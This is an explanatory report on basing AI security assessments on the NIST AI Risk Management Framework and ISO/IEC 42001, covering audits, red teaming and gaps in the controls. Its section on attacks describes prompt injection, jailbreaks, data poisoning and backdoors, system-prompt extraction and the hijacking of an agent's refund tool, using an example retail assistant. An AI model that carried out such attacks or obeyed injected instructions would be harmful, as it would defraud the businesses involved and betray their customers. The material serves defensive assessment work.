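# Using NIST's AI risk guidance and ISO/IEC 42001 as the basis for AI security assessments

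## What the frameworks are and what an AI security assessment is

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) and ISO/IEC 42001 are general guides to how an organisation should manage the artificial intelligence it builds, sells or uses. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency that develops measurement methods and technical guidance. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish many of their standards jointly. NIST provides its framework free as public guidance, and ISO sells its standard. An AI security assessment examines how well an organisation, or one of its AI systems, would withstand deliberate attacks. Assessments have become a business, and many firms describe theirs as "aligned with" one or both frameworks.

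### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST released version 1.0 of its *AI Risk Management Framework* for voluntary use on January 26, 2023, according to the agency's web page for the framework. Congress had called for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST wrote it for organisations of any size in any sector, so it describes outcomes and mostly leaves the methods to the reader.

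Part 1 explains how to think about AI risk and lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. One is "secure and resilient"; others include reliability, privacy and fairness. Part 2, the Core, contains four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and culture. Map covers the setting in which a system will work and the risks that arise there. Measure covers analysing and testing those risks, and Manage covers deciding which to treat and how. Each function is divided into categories and then numbered subcategories, so a label such as "Measure 2.7" identifies a single outcome. According to NIST's *Executive Summary*, Govern applies at every stage of an organisation's risk management, whereas an organisation can apply the other three to a particular system at a particular point in its life.

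*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the European Union's AI Act. It describes the AI RMF as voluntary guidance without certification, so a firm that advertises itself as "NIST AI RMF certified" has not been certified under any NIST scheme. There is still a reason to pay for an assessment against the framework. Dhiman reports that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat it as an expected baseline, and that Colorado's original AI Act recognised both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence, until the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

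The framework has several companion documents. The Playbook suggests actions for each of the subcategories. The Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, applies the framework to systems that produce content such as text and images. Dhiman counts twelve risk areas and more than two hundred suggested actions in it. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

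NIST is now revising version 1.0. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. None of those is a security topic, though the revision may well go beyond these removals. For now, assessors should state in their reports which version they used, since subcategory numbers could change.

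### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records by which an organisation governs its AI. It has the same structure as ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, and ISO 9001, the quality management standard, so a company certified to either will find most of the management processes familiar.

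Clauses 1 to 3 deal with scope, references and definitions. The mandatory requirements are in clauses 4 to 10:

- Clause 4: work out the organisation's context and decide which AI systems and teams the management system covers.
- Clause 5: secure the commitment of senior leaders, who approve an AI policy and assign responsibility.
- Clause 6: assess AI risks, plan their treatment and set objectives.
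- Clause 7: provide resources, competent people and documentation.
- Clause 8: put the plans into operation and keep control of the processes.
- Clause 9: monitor performance, run internal audits and hold management reviews.
- Clause 10: correct what has gone wrong and keep improving.

Annex A lists controls, usually counted as 38, under nine objectives. They cover matters such as AI policy, data, the system life cycle, impact assessment and relations with suppliers. Annex B gives guidance on implementing the controls, Annex C lists sources of AI risk and Annex D discusses use in different sectors. An organisation that wants a certificate must meet every clause, but it can leave out a control if it gives its reasons in the Statement of Applicability, which lists the Annex A controls it applies and those it excludes. Two certified companies may therefore have committed to different controls,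 and their certificates may cover different parts of their business.

Certification is voluntary. A certification body, which an accreditation body should have approved, audits the organisation and issues a certificate that typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. Snowflake's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Explained*, written by a data-platform company that holds the certificate, recommends certification partly because a supplier can demonstrate responsible practice without exposing model details or internal architecture. This is convenient for the supplier but a problem for a customer with a security question, because those details are where an attacker would look. Snowflake advertises its own certificate, which gives some weight to its concession that a certificate "doesn't answer every technical question".

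### Five services under similar names

A buyer who asks the market for an "AI security assessment" may receive any of the following.

| Service | Who does it | What they examine | What the client receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap assessment | A consultancy or the organisation's own staff | Policies, records and interview answers, item by item against a framework | A list of missing or weak items and a plan for fixing them |
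| Certification audit | A certification body | The AI management system, against clauses 4 to 10 and the applicable controls | An audit report and, if the organisation passes, a certificate |
| Penetration test | Security testers, usually from an outside firm | A named system with its software, accounts and connections | Exploitable flaws, with evidence, severity and advice on repair |
| Red-team exercise | Specialists who play a chosen adversary | Whether they can reach an agreed goal by any route that the rules allow | An account of the attacks they tried and the goals they reached |
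| Automated scan | A vendor or the client, using a software tool | The system's responses to a batch of attack prompts, or its known software flaws and settings | A score or a list of failures |

To illustrate the differences, suppose a retailer runs a support assistant on a large language model. The assistant reads customers' emails, looks up orders in a database and can issue refunds.

A gap assessor would ask whether someone at the retailer owns the assistant, whether the risk assessment mentions fraud and whether anybody recorded the decision to launch. The certification auditor independently reviews much of the same material against one standard, and samples records to check whether staff follow the retailer's own procedures. Neither would normally send the assistant a hostile email, but a penetration tester would, and would also attack the login page, the server and the link to the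 order database. A red team might receive a single goal, such as getting a refund for an order that never existed, and choose its own method. A scanner could send several thousand prewritten prompts overnight and count the bad answers, but might never trigger the refund tool.

Sellers use these names loosely, especially "red teaming". In *AI Red Teaming*, written for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Spring and Bawa define it as the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems. That definition excludes testing by a developer's in-house team, which developers commonly call red teaming. It also covers safety, so an exercise that only checks whether a chatbot will produce offensive text could count as red teaming without testing anything related to the retailer's refunds. Spring and Bawa mention penetration testing, vulnerability scanning and configuration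 testing as distinct kinds of technical testing. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) distinguish broad automated assessments from targeted work by expert red teams. They warn that current evaluations of either sort may underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could find.

Spring and Bawa also argue that AI testing belongs within the established discipline of software testing, and that specialists in AI evaluation should stop reinventing it. They point out that older software also had the safety risks and unpredictable behaviour that people often treat as peculiar to AI. Flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, led to several deaths. In 2021, changing a byte or so of network input could give an attacker control of the widely used web server NGINX. The argument is convincing for the retailer's server, database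 and staff accounts, which an intruder can abuse whether or not the system includes a language model. It is less helpful for attacks on the model itself, where the techniques are new. Spring and Bawa accept that testers will have to adapt their tools, and a tester who knows only software testing or only AI evaluation will miss many of the possible problems.

### The attacks

NIST AI 100-2, a free NIST publication by Vassilev and colleagues, catalogues attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data and process it. It excludes conventional intrusions, which the existing cybersecurity literature covers. This report uses the catalogue's vocabulary.

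Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its developer's instructions and the material it works on through the same channel, as text. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which a database runs what someone typed into a form as if it were a command. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a customer tells the retailer's assistant to disregard its rules and approve a refund. A jailbreak is a related attack that uses a prompt to get around the restrictions on what a model may produce. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the instruction in something the model will read later, such as invisible text at the foot of an email. The user in this case has done nothing wrong and is often the victim.

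Evasion means altering an input, often in a way no human would notice, so that a model produces the wrong output. Researchers have made vision systems classify stop signs as speed limit signs. If the retailer used a classifier to check photographs of damaged goods, getting it to accept a doctored photograph would be an evasion attack.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker controls part of the data a model learns from. Some public training sets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Poisoning can create a backdoor, where a particular word or phrase changes the model's behaviour whenever it appears. In a similar attack that needs no access to training, someone slips a document into the collection an assistant consults when it answers questions.

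Model extraction is an attack that uses carefully chosen queries to steal information about a model, such as its architecture or parameters. Vassilev and colleagues cite work that used such queries to recover one layer of commercial language models, up to certain symmetries, with only outside access. Extracting the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, is a separate and generally easier attack. A small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of the prompts for some combinations of model and dataset.

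Attackers can also misuse the tools of an agent, which is a model that can call other software, such as a browser, a database or the retailer's refund function. An attacker who gets instructions into the agent, usually by prompt injection, either directly or through a planted document, can have it carry out the attacker's task in place of the user's or alongside it. Vassilev and colleagues call this hijacking. The harm is greater than with a chatbot that only writes text, because the retailer's assistant can pay out money.

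The catalogue also sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's internals, and testers assume this level of knowledge to find the worst case. A black-box attacker has little beyond the ordinary user interface, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. Test results mean little unless the reader knows which kind of attacker was assumed, because a system that resists black-box attacks may still fail against someone who has studied its defences.

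NIST AI 100-2 also notes that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that modern cryptography often relies on. Most defences are therefore used because they seem to work, and a new technique may defeat them. Vassilev and colleagues judged in 2025 that current models remained highly vulnerable to direct prompt injection. They suggest designing systems on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output once malicious people can reach it. For the retailer, that might mean capping refunds or having a member of staff approve them. The catalogue does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application, so an assessor can take the names of attacks from it but has to find the criteria for passing elsewhere.

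NIST (2026) released a draft successor on November 9, with comments open until December 18. The draft focuses on attacks on agents and adds an index of them. It refers throughout to "SI systems". Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI". NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page modified in September 2026, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

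### A property of an organisation and a property of a system

Gap assessments and certification audits provide evidence about who in an organisation makes decisions about AI, what they have to record and whether they do so. Penetration tests, red-team exercises and scans instead examine a particular system, as it was configured when the testers worked on it. ISO/IEC 42001 clearly concerns the organisation, since, as Dhiman puts it, the standard governs the organisation's processes. The AI RMF is harder to classify because its Map, Measure and Manage functions can apply to a single system, but a record of having followed them still describes what the organisation did.

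Good management should make secure systems more likely, because someone has to commission tests and make sure problems are fixed. But an organization can have one without the other. The retailer could keep excellent records and pass its audit while still running an assistant that gives refunds to anyone who hides the right sentence in an email. A two-person start-up with no AI policy would fail the same audit, but an attacker would have very little to gain from its chatbot if all it can do is give the opening hours.

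## Choosing a framework and reading what it says about attacks

An organisation may choose the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 for reasons that have little to do with attacks, such as a customer's request or a mention in law. The assessor then has to work out what the chosen framework means for security testing. Neither framework requires anyone to attack an AI system or sets a level of resistance that a system must reach, though the AI RMF's companion documents suggest red-team exercises. ISO/IEC 42001's requirements do not mention such exercises, but an organisation can use the standard to commit itself to attack testing and have an auditor check that it kept the commitment.

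### Reasons for choosing each framework

Dhiman reports that US government agencies increasingly treat the AI RMF as a baseline, which gives their suppliers a reason to start with it. There is no NIST certificate, though, so a supplier has to explain its practices to each customer or pay a consultancy to write an assessment. A company that sells to many large businesses may prefer ISO/IEC 42001 because it can send all of them the same certificate.

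Some laws also give limited legal protection to companies that use a recognised framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits certain uses of AI, such as developing a system to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised AI risk management framework. The Act does not name ISO/IEC 42001, so a certified company would have to argue that the standard qualifies. A company that discovers the violation through adversarial or red-team testing has a defence even if it does not follow a framework. These defences apply only to actions under the Act, so they would not help the retailer from the previous section if a customer sued over personal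 data that an attacker had extracted from its support assistant.

Colorado has repealed and replaced its original AI Act, so a consultancy that still advertises the defence in that Act is offering protection under a repealed law. Clients who do business in Colorado need advice on the replacement.

In the European Union, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create a presumption that a company complies with the AI Act. Under Article 40 of the Act, only harmonised standards whose references the European Commission has published in the Official Journal have that effect, and only for the requirements they cover. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Information technology* lists the standard as SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. The letters EN indicate that the European standards bodies have adopted it, but adoption alone has no effect under Article 40. Those bodies have been drafting another standard, prEN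 18286, for the quality management system that the Act requires from providers of high-risk systems. A buyer told that a certificate "covers" the AI Act can ask the seller for the Official Journal reference.

### MEASURE 2.7 and its suggested actions

The AI RMF devotes one subcategory to security, MEASURE 2.7, under which "AI system security and resilience" should be "evaluated and documented". The phrase "as identified in the MAP function" ties the evaluation to the concerns that the organisation listed earlier, under Map. If the retailer never considered that a customer's email might contain instructions for its assistant, an evaluation that ignores such emails still fits the wording. The wording also doesn't require a good result. If testers obtain false refunds in 40 out of 100 attempts, the retailer still satisfies it by filing their report.

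The two subcategories before MEASURE 2.7 are stricter. MEASURE 2.5 calls for a system that the organisation has "demonstrated to be valid and reliable". MEASURE 2.6, on safety, calls for regular evaluation and for a system whose remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". MEASURE 2.7 includes no such demonstration or limit. An assessor can partly make up for this by using MAP 1.5, under which the organisation determines its risk tolerances, and MANAGE 1.1, under which it decides whether deployment should go ahead. The assessor can then reasonably ask how 40 false refunds compare with the retailer's tolerance and who approved the launch. However, the retailer chooses that tolerance, and under MEASURE 1.1 it can also record that it will not measure some risks at all.

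The Playbook is more practical. myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.7*, a third-party copy of the Playbook's entry, contains ten suggested actions, four of which mention red teaming. They include testing the system under adversarial conditions, recording the range of conditions as well as the results, and looking for mismatches between claimed and observed performance. A buyer could use the last of these to check a vendor's claims. The entry also has questions for organisations to answer in their records. One is what testing, "if any", they have conducted, so an organisation could answer that it has done none.

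One of the suggested metrics is time-to-bypass, the time it takes to get past a defence. NIST sets no target for it, and it would be hard to set one for every system. The time depends on the tester's skill, whether they can see the system prompt and when they start the clock. "Two days to bypass" might mean that an expert worked for two days or that someone left a script running over the weekend. The number is useful only if the report explains how the testers obtained it.

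The Generative AI Profile, formally NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) and numbered AI 600-1, has nine suggested actions of its own for MEASURE 2.7. The most relevant is MS-2.7-007, which recommends red teaming against a list of attacks:

- misuse of the system to attack others, for example by writing malicious code or more convincing phishing emails;
- attacks on generative AI, such as prompt injection;
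- attacks on machine learning more generally, including data poisoning, model extraction, membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data) and sponge examples (inputs designed to waste computing power).

This list is a reasonable start for a test plan, but it omits the tools a model can operate. A tester could complete it without trying to trigger the retailer's refund function.

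Several of the other actions concern content provenance, which means tracing where content came from and whether an AI system produced it. MS-2.7-003 recommends surveying users about their satisfaction with AI-generated content and whether they perceive it as authentic. A consultant could therefore report progress under the framework's security subcategory based on a customer survey. The selection is odd because NIST's public working group for the profile concentrated on governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure, and NIST acknowledges that the actions primarily address those subjects.

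An assessor who looks only at MEASURE 2.7 will miss some advice that a security tester would want. MS-2.6-007 recommends regularly evaluating whether people can get around the system's safety measures, and MS-4.2-001 recommends regular adversarial testing. MS-2.8-002 recommends documenting the instructions that red-teamers receive, which helps a later reader see what they left out. MS-2.5-001 warns against extrapolating from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments".

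These actions are voluntary, and NIST expects organisations to adapt them to their requirements, risk tolerance and resources. None of the red-teaming actions specifies how many attempts to make, how skilled the attackers should be or what success rate is acceptable. An assessor could claim to have followed MS-2.7-007 after an afternoon with a list of prompts or a month of work by specialists. The phrase "aligned with MEASURE 2.7" could describe either, so the client should have the assessor list the actions they carried out and identify who decided what would count as a pass.

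### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

Readers can check what ISO/IEC 42001 requires without relying on a seller's summary, because the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the international text without deviations. Neither clauses 4 to 10 nor the controls in Annex A require an organisation to attack an AI system. The word "security" occurs once in those clauses, in a note to 6.1.4 about the kinds of impact assessment an organisation can choose to require, and does not occur in the Annex A controls.

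An organisation could still address attacks through the risk process in clause 6.1. It must set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones (6.1.1). Its risk assessment process must be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results", and it must assess each risk's consequences and, "where applicable", its realistic likelihood (6.1.2). It then selects treatments, determines which controls they need, compares its controls with Annex A and obtains management's approval for the remaining risk (6.1.3).

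The retailer could do all of this without testing the system. Its risk register might rate a fraudulent refund through prompt injection as unlikely and name an input filter as the treatment, and the head of customer service might sign it. A good auditor would ask why the refund is unlikely, since a guess is hardly a valid result. But the retailer might cite the supplier's documentation or the absence of past incidents, and 6.1.2 does not oblige the auditor to reject that answer.

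Clause 8.3 provides a better argument for testing. The organisation must implement its risk treatment plan and "verify its effectiveness". The retailer could hardly verify a filter against prompt injection without sending it some prompt injections. A log of blocked messages would not be enough, because it contains only the attacks that the filter recognised. The definition of a control in the Bureau of Indian Standards text includes the caution that "Controls may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". An assessor should press this point, but the clause does not specify a method, so a retailer that reviews customer complaints and the filter's settings every month can claim to have verified the treatment without attempting an attack.

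Under Clause 9.1, the organisation also decides what to monitor and measure, how and when. It must keep evidence of the results and evaluate how well the management system is working. It could choose attack success rate as a measure, but it could equally choose the percentage of staff who have completed training.

Control A.6.2.4, on verification and validation, is the provision that most resembles a testing requirement. An organisation that applies it must define and document verification and validation measures for its AI system and "specify criteria for their use". One criterion could be that the team repeats its checks before every release. The criteria need not include a passing result, and the measures need not involve an attacker. The retailer could comply by checking that its assistant answers ordinary questions about orders correctly. Control A.6.2.5 requires the system to meet "appropriate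 requirements" before deployment, but the retailer decides which requirements are appropriate. It could also exclude either control if it gave a justification.

According to B.1, organisations can extend or modify Annex B's guidance on the controls, and they do not have to justify leaving any of it out. A seller could still make the guidance sound compulsory, because ISO and IEC call the annex "normative".

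An organisation can make attack testing compulsory by adding its own control. The controls in Annex A are not exhaustive, and 6.1.3 requires an organisation to identify any others that its risk treatments need. The retailer could require an outside tester to try to obtain refunds that the customer is not owed, before each release and whenever the underlying model changes. A named manager would stop the release if any attempt succeeded. Once the control was in the Statement of Applicability, clause 8.1 would oblige the retailer to carry it out, and an auditor could ask for the records. Customers concerned about security may find such added controls the most informative part of the Statement.

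### The crosswalk that NIST hosts

An assessor who works with both frameworks will want to use the same evidence for each. NIST hosts a crosswalk that matches every AI RMF subcategory to parts of ISO/IEC 42001. It matches MEASURE 2.7 to seven items, all from Annex B. These items have the same numbers as the controls in Annex A, so an assessor can easily see what an organisation would do to satisfy each one.

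| Item matched to MEASURE 2.7 | What the organisation does under the corresponding control |
|---|---|
| B.2.3 Alignment with other organisational policies | Determines where its other policies affect its AI objectives |
| B.3.2 AI roles and responsibilities | Defines and allocates roles |
| B.5.2 AI system impact assessment process | Sets up a process for assessing consequences for people and societies |
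| B.6.1.2 Objectives for responsible development | Documents objectives and builds in measures to achieve them |
| B.6.2.3 Documentation of design and development | Documents how it designed and developed the system |
| B.7.2 Data for development and enhancement | Defines, documents and implements data management processes |
| B.9.3 Objectives for responsible use | Documents objectives for using AI responsibly |

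None of these controls calls for a test. The closest is B.6.2.3, whose guidance lists threats such as data poisoning for designers to consider. The security row omits B.6.2.4, the item on verification and validation, which appears in the rows for MEASURE 2.5, MEASURE 2.6 and ten others. The security row also includes none of the mandatory clauses, whereas the safety row includes clause 8.2 on risk assessment.

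The omission may be an oversight. The crosswalk maps both GOVERN 4.3, on practices that enable AI testing, and MEASURE 2.1, on documenting test sets and tools, to B.6.2.4, so anyone who reads all of it will find the testing control. Someone who uses it one row at a time could miss that control. For example, a consultant who wants to reuse the retailer's ISO evidence in an AI RMF assessment might look up MEASURE 2.7, collect a list of roles, an impact assessment and some design documents, and mark the subcategory as covered, even though its purpose is to evaluate the assistant's security and nobody has done so. A colleague who starts from a red-team report and looks for the matching ISO items would be directed to policies and roles, although the report would be better placed under B.6.2.4 and as evidence for clauses 8.3 and 9.1.

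The crosswalk's heading also refers to an out-of-date text, ISO/IEC FDIS 42001, which was the final draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). This matters little for MEASURE 2.7, because the seven numbers and titles match those in the published standard. Other rows contain clear mistakes. Govern 5.2 appears twice with different matches. One row gives B.3.2, on roles, the title "Management review inputs", and another gives B.2.2, on the AI policy, the title "Customers".

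NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists Microsoft as the provider of this crosswalk, though people may call it NIST's. NIST staff check that each crosswalk on the page reflects the AI RMF accurately, but NIST says a listing does not imply that it endorses the other framework or that either framework covers everything in the other. The page now labels a crosswalk to the final draft of ISO/IEC 23894, a standard on AI risk management, "superseded" and offers a revised version from August 2025. It lists no revised crosswalk for ISO/IEC 42001. Until there is one, an assessor should check each row against the published standard, add any missing items and identify those additions as their own judgement.

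### A study that counts the gaps

The close reading above relies on judgement, but Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the problem. In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, they audited three documents line by line: the AI RMF, the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, and the EU's ALTAI, a self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. They did not include ISO/IEC 42001.

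Five researchers independently read the documents, looking for recommendations that could compromise security if someone implemented them as written, and recorded each passage and its problem. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any concerns they could not agree on. Four experts from industry checked the remaining findings. The researchers measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. They obtained 0.88 for the AI RMF, 0.84 for the UK toolkit and 0.90 for ALTAI, all above 0.8, the level they treat as highly reliable.

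They also sorted the concerns by cause, such as an ambiguous specification or a process without enough detail, and scored each one:

risk score = probability (1 to 5) × severity (1 to 4)

For instance, a "likely" problem with "critical" consequences scores 4 × 3 = 12 out of 20. The team averaged these scores to get a Risk Severity Index for each document, and calculated three other indices. They found 136 concerns in all. They report that the AI RMF leaves 69.23% of the identified risks unaddressed, and that 80% of the high-risk concerns in the UK toolkit remain unresolved.

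The 69.23% is a share of the concerns that Madhavan and colleagues identified by auditing documents. They attacked no systems, so the figure does not measure what proportion of real attacks would succeed against an organisation that follows the AI RMF. The probabilities are also judgements, and multiplying them by severity can hide important differences. An unlikely catastrophe (1 × 4) gets the same score as a likely but negligible fault (4 × 1). High agreement between readers shows that they recognised the same passages as problems, but not that those passages have led to a breach.

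An audit that counts missing instructions may also be unfair to the AI RMF, because the framework leaves methods to its users and such an audit is bound to find many gaps. Madhavan and colleagues largely accept this, and direct their criticism at organisations that rely on the frameworks for security, which was never the frameworks' main purpose. The close reading of MEASURE 2.7 supports that criticism. The percentages should carry much less weight, particularly as they come from a first version marked as work in progress. Madhavan and colleagues revised the paper in July 2025, so anyone who quotes a figure should give the version.

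### NIST's more specific drafts

NIST has two projects under way that could eventually give assessors more to work with. One is the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, which applies the agency's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. That framework is separate from the AI RMF and more established. NIST published a preliminary draft of the profile (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) on December 16, 2025, and took comments until January 30, 2026. Only one of the draft's three focus areas, "Secure", covers protecting AI systems. "Defend" covers using AI for cyber defence, and "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI. Assessors could therefore base an assessment on the profile and spend much of their time on AI-written phishing emails and very little on the client's own chatbot.

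NIST planned to follow this with an initial public draft in 2026. In August, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026) were still collecting ideas for that draft in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*. Participants at the January workshop had discussed the attack surfaces of AI systems, the need for consistent terms and the case for more specific guidance with worked use cases. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, argues that the profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs even though it is not binding. That prediction concerns an unfinished document, so it may be a good reason to read the draft but not to buy a certificate of alignment with it.

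The other project is a set of overlays for SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular kind of system. This approach is promising for attack testing because the catalogue already contains a penetration testing control, CA-8, which an overlay could adapt to language models. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes overlays for five situations: using generative AI such as an assistant, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, running a single agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS on October 20, 2026, to comply with the executive order on "super intelligence", so both names are in use.

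Progress on the overlays has been slow. NIST released a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay in January 2026, but its project page offers no full public draft of any overlay. The retailer's assistant answers customers and issues refunds, so it would fall under the overlays for assistants or single agents, which do not yet have even an outline. NIST also intends the November draft of its attack catalogue to inform future guides to assessing the security of these systems. For now, the overlays are still plans, so an assessor who cites them has to take the tests and the criteria for passing them from somewhere else.

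## Auditing the management system and checking the certificate

An ISO/IEC 42001 certification auditor works from documents, interviews and records, following the procedure in ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems of any kind. A genuine certificate may not cover the AI system a buyer cares about, and some certification bodies have had far less scrutiny than others, so the buyer should check both what the certificate covers and how well scrutinized the body that issued it has been.

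### Defining what the auditor will examine

Before the audit, the organisation writes a scope statement. Manimbo and Sigman (2026), who work for the certification body Schellman, explain in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* that the statement names the AI systems covered and identifies the organisation as a developer, provider or user of AI. The role matters because companies often share responsibility for a system. The retailer from the earlier sections did not build the language model behind its support assistant, so the auditor would want to know how the retailer manages the supplier that did.

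The retailer could put the assistant in scope, or it could include only the software that recommends products. Either choice could lead to a certificate in the company's name, but in the second case no auditor would have considered the refunds.

The retailer then assesses how its AI systems could affect people, assesses the risks and records them in a register that it must show the auditor. It also writes the Statement of Applicability. Buyers of software that drafts this document automatically should ask where the software gets its list of controls. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) counts 281 links in the crosswalk that NIST hosts: 202 lead to the guidance in Annex B, 79 to the mandatory clauses and none to the controls in Annex A. A program can guess the control because the numbering in Annex B matches that in Annex A, but it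 cannot work out from a crosswalk which controls the retailer has good reason to exclude.

### The two audit stages

Stage 1 typically takes one or two days, according to Sigman's *ISO 42001* (2025). The auditor reads the policies and other documents to judge whether the management system is well designed and whether the organisation is ready for the full audit. At the retailer, this would include checking that the scope, the risk register and the Statement of Applicability are consistent. If the register lists prompt injection as a serious risk but the Statement includes no control for it, the retailer would need to fix the gap before stage 2.

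Stage 2 usually takes one to three weeks, depending on the scope. The auditor interviews staff, watches them work and collects evidence that they do what the documents describe. For example, the auditor might ask the head of customer service who can approve a new version of the assistant, then ask for the approval records of several recent versions.

Auditors sample records, so they can miss a lapse. Suppose the retailer released twelve versions of its assistant last year and skipped a required test for one of them. An auditor who picks four releases at random has a 4 in 12 chance, about 33%, of picking the untested one. If the retailer skipped three tests, the chance of finding at least one is about 75%:

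1 − (9/12 × 8/11 × 7/10 × 6/9) ≈ 0.75

Sampling is fairly good at finding repeated failures but much worse at finding an isolated one, and a single untested release may be enough for an attacker.

An auditor who finds an untested release reports a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement. A single untested release would probably be a minor nonconformity, but it would be major if it cast doubt on whether the management system works at all, for instance because nobody had run the tests since spring. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the certification body must verify that the organisation has corrected a major nonconformity before it grants the certificate. For a minor one, it can accept a plan for correcting it, so a newly certified company may still have unresolved problems. Customers can ask for the list of open nonconformities. Someone who did not take part in the audit must make the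 final certification decision.

Sigman describes the yearly surveillance audits as abbreviated reviews that focus on clauses 8 to 10 and a sample of the Annex A controls, so an auditor might not check a particular control in a given year. The certificate lasts three years, and renewing it requires a full recertification audit. During that time, the retailer could replace its language model several times and keep its certificate, as long as staff followed their procedures for each change.

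### Evidence for the verification and validation control

The standard does not list acceptable evidence for control A.6.2.4, on verification and validation, but the control's wording suggests what an auditor would ask for and how much each item would help show that the control is met.

| Evidence | What the auditor can confirm | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A written test procedure | Someone approved it, and it specifies when staff must test | Whether the test cases resemble real attacks |
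| Test records for a sample of releases | Staff ran the tests before each release and recorded the results | Whether the tests were difficult enough |
| An outside firm's penetration test report | The firm tested the assistant on a certain date, within stated limits | Whether a more skilled or patient tester would have succeeded |
| Repair tickets and retest results | Someone fixed each flaw and tested the repair | Whether a reworded attack would still work |

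An organisation could pass with only the first two items.

The auditor would not normally run a test. Sigman describes stage 2 as including interviews, observation and evidence collection, and does not mention the auditor testing anything. An auditor could watch the retailer's engineers run their own test suite, but this would mainly show that the engineers know the procedure, because they would have chosen the test cases.

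In *AI Penetration Testing*, Parsons argues that organisations seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification should still buy penetration tests, but writes that testing provides evidence that the standard "doesn't explicitly require". Parsons is a consultant at LRQA, which sells both AI penetration tests and the certification, and so would have good reason to call the tests compulsory if they were. The admission is therefore good evidence that a company can be certified without a penetration test.

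### Who checks the auditor

A firm can issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without anyone's approval. An accredited certificate carries more weight because an accreditation body has examined the issuing firm. These bodies include ANAB in the United States, UKAS in the United Kingdom and RvA in the Netherlands. According to Sigman, the accreditation body reviews the firm's audit methods and the competence of its teams, and observes an audit in progress, known as a witness audit. It reassesses the firm every year. Sigman recalls that one organisation claimed to be the first certified company before the final draft of the standard had come out. Schellman, the first body ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, gains when buyers insist on accreditation, but the advice to insist on it is sound.

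Accreditation bodies assess certification bodies against ISO/IEC 17021-1, which ISO/IEC 42006 has supplemented for AI since July 2025. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) explains that the supplement sets specific competence criteria for auditors because this certification market is new. The table of contents published by ISO (2025) includes headings on technical competence, conflicts of interest and the use of outside technical experts. Nearly half of the document's 31 pages are taken up by a mandatory annex on audit time and worked examples of how to calculate it. Without such rules, a certification body could undercut its competitors by sending fewer auditors for fewer days.

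ISO and IEC published the supplement about nineteen months after ISO/IEC 42001 itself. Tesseract Academy has put together a timeline from public announcements:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001, and certification can begin |
| September 24, 2024 | ANAB accredits Schellman |
| December 2024 | RvA accredits BSI |
| July 7, 2025 | ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42006 |
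| November 17, 2025 | BSI announces that UKAS has accredited it |

The timeline shows no accreditation for this standard during the first nine months. From September 2024 to July 2025, accreditation bodies could approve certifiers, but only against more general requirements. Tesseract Academy adds that early certificates are not worthless and that this history does not necessarily mean anyone behaved improperly. Some of these certificates will be in use for a while, since a three-year certificate from June 2025 lasts until June 2028. A customer who receives one may want to ask whether the certification body has since passed an assessment against ISO/IEC 42006 and carried out a surveillance audit.

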